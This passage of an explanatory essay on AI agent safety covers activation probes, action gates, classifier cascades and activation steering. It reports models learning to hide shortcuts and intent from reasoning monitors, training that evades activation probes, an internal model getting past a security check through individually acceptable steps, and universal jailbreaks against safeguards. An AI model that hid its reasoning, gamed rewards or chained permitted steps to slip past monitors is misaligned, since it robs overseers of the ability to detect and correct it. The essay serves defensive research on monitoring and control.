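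Probes for personal data, which a monitor for P1 would need, were the most fragile. Their AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Some updates had trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data, which may explain part of the difference. But it can't explain all of it, because other updates retrained refusal behavior and refusal probes mostly still worked.

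The information was usually still in the activations, only in a different place. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix A that converts the new activations, x′, into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted activations:

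token score = w · (A x′)

In a separate test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC, but the personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC. AUROC alone is again not enough, so an operator who makes this repair should also check the threshold on fresh harmless cases.

The two models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the largest ones. Operators of those models should probably still retest a probe after every fine-tuning, as operators of small models should, because they can't tell from its output whether it has gone stale. A stale probe continues to produce scores, and a drop in alarms could just as easily mean that the agent is behaving better. Fine-tuning doesn't make the gate for P2 stale, because its running totals don't depend on the model's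 weights.

### When acting on a correct prediction does harm

An accurate alarm can still make matters worse if the response to it is bad. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's steps and predict whether the agent would fail its task. This critic is a text monitor, not a probe, but the paper's main finding is about what happens after the alarm, so it is relevant to both. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks not used in training. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation.

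On a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% or lower. They lowered the success rate of an agent running on GLM-4.7 by zero to four percentage points. They helped only in a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, and the best statistically significant result there was an increase from 5.8% to 8.6%.

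Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a 50-task pilot in the household simulation, the failure rate p was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The formula gives 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. For an agent that fails only 40% of its tasks, the same r and d give a loss of 29 points. The break-even failure rate is d / (r + d), which is 82% here, and below it the agent loses more successes than it gains.

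Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because the agents often could not use the correction. Even if the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on the questions would have risen by just four to eight points. In one test, agents succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% with the critic intervening, and 49% with interventions at random steps, made about as often as the critic did. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, which diverted agents that were about to succeed anyway. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention, which seems like good advice for any alarm that interrupts an agent.

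However, they measured task success, which is not the goal in safety. An operator who stops an agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger will not mind much that the task fails. But in safety too, an interrupted agent changes its behavior in ways that can't be predicted from the monitor's accuracy, as some of Ray's blocked agents seem to have done. Ending the run avoids this, but then every false alarm ends a harmless run.

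### Training a model against its own monitor

Developers can use a working monitor in training by penalizing the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behavior, but it can also do so by continuing the behavior without setting off the monitor.

Training on a task that is impossible within its limits can teach a model to look for workarounds. Suppose a model attempts such a task 100 times. In 90 attempts it respects the limits and scores zero. In the other ten it finds a workaround that would score one, but in eight of those it mentions the workaround in its written reasoning, and a penalty from the monitor reduces the score to zero. Only the two attempts that don't mention the workaround earn a reward, so training makes the model more likely to use workarounds without mentioning them. If the task had an honest solution, attempts that found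 it would also earn the reward, and this effect would be weaker.

In 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light. With enough pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent, according to thezvi's summary of the result in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

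Google later made the same mistake by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in that reasoning. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

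In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing them in the other run, although this run was small and not part of any released model's training.

Google's finding is about text and applies to activations only by analogy. Activation monitors could be more reliable than the analogy suggests, because a model can easily leave a sentence out of its written reasoning, but the computation behind a shortcut has to happen somewhere in its activations. But a probe detects only a narrow pattern in those activations, and Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often moves the pattern even when nothing rewards the model for moving it. More directly, *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that training can teach language models to evade some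 activation monitors.

Developers have responded to this risk differently. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google instead uses alarms to find and repair weaknesses in its training environments, which removes the reward for the behavior without penalizing the model for being caught. Anthropic, by contrast, uses a modified version of its escape classifier in training. Google's approach looks safer, because a monitor that has never influenced training can still provide independent evidence about the result. A developer who trains against one monitor should at least keep a different one out of training to check whether the behavior has stopped or only become harder to detect.

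Even that precaution does not remove all the selection pressure. If developers keep adjusting a model until the reserved monitor raises no alarm and then release that version, they are selecting for models that don't trigger the monitor as well as for safe ones. This selection is much weaker than training because they choose among a few versions rather than millions of attempts. But the absence of an alarm after many rounds of adjustment is weaker evidence of good behavior than the absence of one on the monitor's first run.

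## How enforcement and internal monitoring work together

A gate works only if someone has written the right rule, and an activation monitor only if someone has collected the right examples. They also differ in what they can promise and in who is able to run them:

| | Gate on actions | Activation monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it works from | The proposed action and the gate's own records | The vectors the model computes |
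| When it can act | Just before an effect | At any token, often well before an effect |
| What it can guarantee | That effects never break a rule it can decide exactly, if all of them pass through it | At most an error rate, on cases like those in its tests |
| How it usually fails | An uncovered route, a missing rule or wrong records | Misses, false alarms, and scores that go stale when the model changes |
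| Who can run it | Whoever controls the tools | Whoever runs the model |

### Who can read the activations

Many companies use a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so they cannot read the model's activations or train their own probe. To do either, a company needs an open-weight model running on machines it controls.

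Customers of a closed model depend on the monitoring that its provider chooses to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations in higher-risk uses. A separate misalignment monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. Business customers can have this monitor's alerts sent to their own security teams, but the monitor does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. In another interface, it can raise an alert for some requests but cannot pause the work, because it cannot link those requests into one conversation.

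The provider, by contrast, can read the activations but usually doesn't have the customer's payment records, so it cannot apply P2. It seems sensible for the provider to run the monitor and the customer to run the gate, with the provider's alerts as one of the gate's inputs.

### Whether a sound gate is enough

The claim that sound enforcement makes internal monitoring unnecessary needs three premises:

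1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate applies its policy without error.
3. Every harmful sequence of effects breaks the policy.

Engineers can nearly satisfy the coverage premise by drawing one boundary around the agent, although OpenAI's escape in July shows how easily they can misjudge coverage. A gate can apply P2 and P3 without error, but not P1. The policy premise is the hardest to defend.

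Suppose the assistant pays a supplier $900, which is under the cap. It might do so because the user owes the money, or because training has left it with a hidden preference for that supplier. If the effects are the same in both cases, a policy about effects has to allow both or forbid both, and no improvement to the gate can change that. Recording where the account number came from, as FORGE does, would help if a planted email had caused the payment, but not if a hidden preference had, because the preference wouldn't appear in that record.

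The activations might differ between the two runs, so a probe could in principle tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished two identical denials, but a probe for payments would need labelled examples of payments made for bad reasons, which are hard to get. A single such payment may also do little harm, and the reason behind it matters mainly because it helps predict what the agent will do next.

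Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. In one case, it got past a security check through steps that could each have looked acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run, can pause it, and asks the user to take a look. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low in severity. (A replayed model doesn't always repeat its original behavior, so this is only rough evidence.)

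This case counts only against gates that check each action separately. P2 already covers a sequence, since it stops ten transfers of $150 even though each would be allowed on its own. Gates fail here if nobody foresaw the harmful sequence or if no single gate has a record of all of it. The Astra system card warns that a user can spread permitted steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

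Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure a good result. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even when enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. That completion rate combines safety with competence, so it doesn't show how much harm enforcement failed to prevent.

The argument for relying on a gate alone therefore works for harms that someone has expressed as exact rules. If the gate for P2 is sound, a probe adds nothing to the guarantee that transfers stay under the cap. But operators also care about harms that nobody has written rules for, and the gate prevents those only by accident.

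### Whether only internal monitoring addresses the real danger

The opposite claim is that gates deal with trivial problems, while the real danger can be found only inside the model. This also needs three premises:

1. The real danger is a model that pursues harmful goals.
2. Those goals show up in the activations, and external checks miss them.
3. Detecting them prevents the harm.

The premise about goals leaves out ordinary mistakes. The agents in Reddy and colleagues' test had no harmful goal when they believed the dishonest airline customer. Even a perfect probe for harmful goals would not have flagged them, but the gate still prevented the error.

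The Bird Labs case showed that the premise about activations is only partly true. In any case, a model with harmful goals still has to affect something outside itself to cause most kinds of harm. A cap on transfers, for example, limits a scheming model as much as a confused one.

Detection prevents harm only if it leads to enforcement, meaning something that can stop the action. Wang tested this with a language model that reviewed an agent's plan, changing only whether the reviewer's alarms stopped the agent. Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the software just logged the alarms, and in 10.8% when an alarm ended the run. On five commercial models, attacks succeeded in at most 2% of runs when alarms ended the run, and the false-alarm rate on 50 harmless tasks was also at most 2%. In a larger test, however, attacks on Grok-4.3 still succeeded 31.7% of the time because the software often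 could not parse the reviewer's verdict.

A better argument for internal monitoring is that gates may become less reliable as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The virtual machines and kernels that gates rely on may have such flaws too. An operator who can no longer be confident that the gate will stop the agent has more reason to want a warning that the agent is trying to get around it. OpenAI writes that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment".

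### Using an alarm to block an action

The most direct combination is a gate that blocks whenever the probe raises an alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version that the company introduced in July 2026. Classifiers read the activations while the model writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the software stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the reply or let it continue. A false alarm that this check corrects delays the reply only briefly.

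OpenAI's full monitoring system caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work for many forbidden requests, in every round of its cybersecurity testing. It often needed only hours, though it had much more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

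A gate that acts on a probe's alarms has the same error rates as the probe, even if the gate's code is correct. Suppose engineers prove that the gate blocks an action if and only if the probe raises an alarm. If the probe misses 20% of violations, the gate still lets that 20% through, because the proof doesn't cover the probe's accuracy. In Ray's terms, such a gate is a fallible judge, so the limit on how well a fallible judge can trade off misses against false alarms also applies to the gate.

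Requiring a separate check to confirm each alarm reduces false blocks but lets more violations through. If a probe flags 90% of violations and the check confirms 90% of those, the system blocks only 81% of violations.

An operator can add a probe without weakening any exact rule if the probe's alarms can only add refusals. The gate then allows a transfer only if the total stays under the cap and the probe raises no alarm. P2 holds even if the probe is useless. If a low score could instead raise the cap for "trusted" runs, P2 would no longer hold, because anyone who could fool the probe could get past the cap.

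### Narrowing permissions and limiting losses

A monitor that raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking actions may still be useful for narrowing permissions. After an alarm, the assistant might still read and draft emails but need approval for each transfer, or its transfer cap might fall from $1,000 to $50. An ordinary gate can enforce the lower cap exactly, but the monitor may fail to raise the alarm that triggers it.

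An alarm can also trigger human review. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses an Astra task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the task and continue, but a task running through the API stops. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action first, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also expects it to interrupt some legitimate work. Asking the user makes sense if the model may be exceeding the user's instructions, but not if the user is the attacker. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

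A gate can also limit the damage when the monitor misses something. Under P2, an agent that the monitor fails to flag can send at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient. But P2 doesn't limit the number of recipients, so an agent with 50 possible recipients could send $50,000 in a day. An operator who wants to limit losses also needs a cap on the daily total. The right cap depends partly on how quickly someone would notice a problem. If staff review transfers every two days, the agent could send up to twice the cap before anyone acts.

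Limiting losses in this way is the best available protection against a payment that is permitted but made for a bad reason, and it doesn't require anyone to know the reason.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a probe and an external classifier together to decide whether to block Claude's output. It is meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system controls output rather than tool calls because the text itself is the danger. The name refers to a "constitution" of written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for the classifiers.

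The system works as follows:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe reads activations from all its layers and updates a score at each token. The score is a moving average.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues and nothing else checks it.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the reply together and produces its own score.
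4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. With a refusal threshold of 0.5 (an invented figure), the system would refuse even though the classifier alone would not. The classifier therefore can't automatically override the probe, as it could if it were used only to confirm the probe's alarms.

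Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is difficult because the labels apply to whole replies. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with little penalty, but training penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.

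They compared the final system with three others. The exchange classifier is a single language model that reads prompts and replies together. The two-stage cascade uses a small language model to select what a larger one checks.

| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
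| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that the probe and the external classifier together add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers of 2025. The increase is smaller because the probe passes few requests to the external classifier. Out of a million requests in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe would have passed on about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500.

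The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original system, but the previous-generation version in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe mainly reduced the compute the system needed rather than its refusal rate.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Nobody found a method that worked for all eight. This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. The two-stage cascade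 is another reason for caution, because its official testing program found no method that worked for all the questions, but experts outside the program found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### When two detectors miss the same cases

Combining detectors works best if they make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, even though the second pair needed more computation. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. They chose the weights that performed best on the test data, which may slightly inflate the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

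The size of the benefit follows from a short formula. Suppose two detectors each miss a share p of violations, and a violation gets through only if both miss it. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

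At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second detector removes less than half of the misses, though an operator who assumed independence would expect it to remove nine-tenths. If either detector can block an action and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is 1% when their false alarms always coincide and 2% when they never do. Detectors whose mistakes overlap less therefore catch more violations together, but they also block more harmless actions unless the operator raises their thresholds.

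In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on agents' actions fail together. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and they did so 1.3% of the time. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above.

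A detector's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the combination. Yang extended the rules and cut their misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. Operators should therefore test the whole combination as well as each part. Wang's results also suggest that language models share weaknesses. Having a different model review the agent's plan was the least effective of four defenses, which Wang attributes to blind spots common to safety-trained models.

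Yang's figures come from a fixed set of actions, and nobody was trying to defeat the checks. An attacker would look for cases that both checks miss, and might find them even if the checks' errors are independent on ordinary cases. The developers had also tuned the rules on some of the same cases, and the rules missed 52.9% on an outside collection. Yang did not test activation probes, so the evidence that probes make different mistakes from language models comes mainly from Anthropic.

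Developers can try to make errors less correlated by building their safeguards separately. OpenAI keeps Astra's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate our safeguards".

### Enforcing limits by changing activations

An operator who can read activations can usually also change them while the model runs. Software could therefore combine monitoring and enforcement by correcting a dangerous internal state instead of raising an alarm.

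The simplest method is steering, which adds a fixed vector v to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a vector that makes the small model Qwen3-8B more likely to refuse. At a strength (α) of 1, the vector made little difference, and refusals of jailbreaks rose as the strength increased. The model refused almost no harmless requests up to a strength of 5, but about 21% of them at the strongest setting. Steering of this kind changes behavior by degrees, and no setting makes violations impossible.

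*ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several methods, including CAST and SafeSwitch, that steer a model only when a detector finds signs of harm in its activations. These methods interfere less with harmless requests, but when the detector is wrong, they steer harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Steering may also make the model easier to attack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering vectors can partly overlap with the direction that controls refusal.

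Activation capping looks more like a rule. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged a model's activations in its usual role as an assistant, and subtracted the average when it was playing other characters. The result is a direction, v, that indicates how assistant-like the model's current state is. Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the position of the activations h along that direction:

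new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position h · v is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. After this step the position is never below 5, whatever the user wrote.

Lu and colleagues applied this at eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. About 40% of the harmful responses remained, even though the minimum held every time. One reason is that position along the axis doesn't determine whether a response is harmful. In the same study, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

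The right minimum also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. When they set the minimum using English, the model's ordinary state was above it in English but below it in the other 30 languages. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal behavior in every language tested except English. They also tested steering toward the assistant on a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, and harmful assistance fell from 51.1% to 22.9% of responses.

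A more elaborate method borrows from control theory, where engineers use similar mathematics to keep robots within safe limits. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a function b that should be positive when the activations are safe and negative when they are not. As the model writes, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies:

change in b per step ≥ −α × b

With α = 0.5 and b = 2, b may fall by at most 1 in the next step. At b = 0 it may not fall, so the activations cannot cross the boundary. If b is already −2, it must rise by at least 1. In practice this is approximate, because the method treats the model's activations as changing smoothly when they jump from one token to the next.

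Tran and colleagues report that this substantially reduced successful attacks in four families of models. They also state that the guarantee depends on b capturing the intended safety property. That is a strong assumption, because b is a classifier trained on examples with rough labels. Every token in an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, including harmless tokens.

These methods can enforce a boundary on activations, but so far they have only made the intended behavior more likely. *LiSeCo* (2024), an earlier method based on control theory, proves where the activations will lie and treats the effect on the text as a separate question. The gap between controlling activations and controlling behavior is especially wide for P2, because whether a transfer breaks the cap depends on the day's earlier payments, which may not be in the model's input.

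Even if steering doesn't prevent every harmful attempt, it can reduce the number that get past other safeguards. If steering cuts harmful attempts from 51 in 100 to 23, a probe that misses 20% of them would let through about five instead of ten, provided that the remaining attempts are no harder to detect. The operator would have to check this, because steering changes the activations that the probe reads, and a threshold set on the unsteered model may no longer be right.
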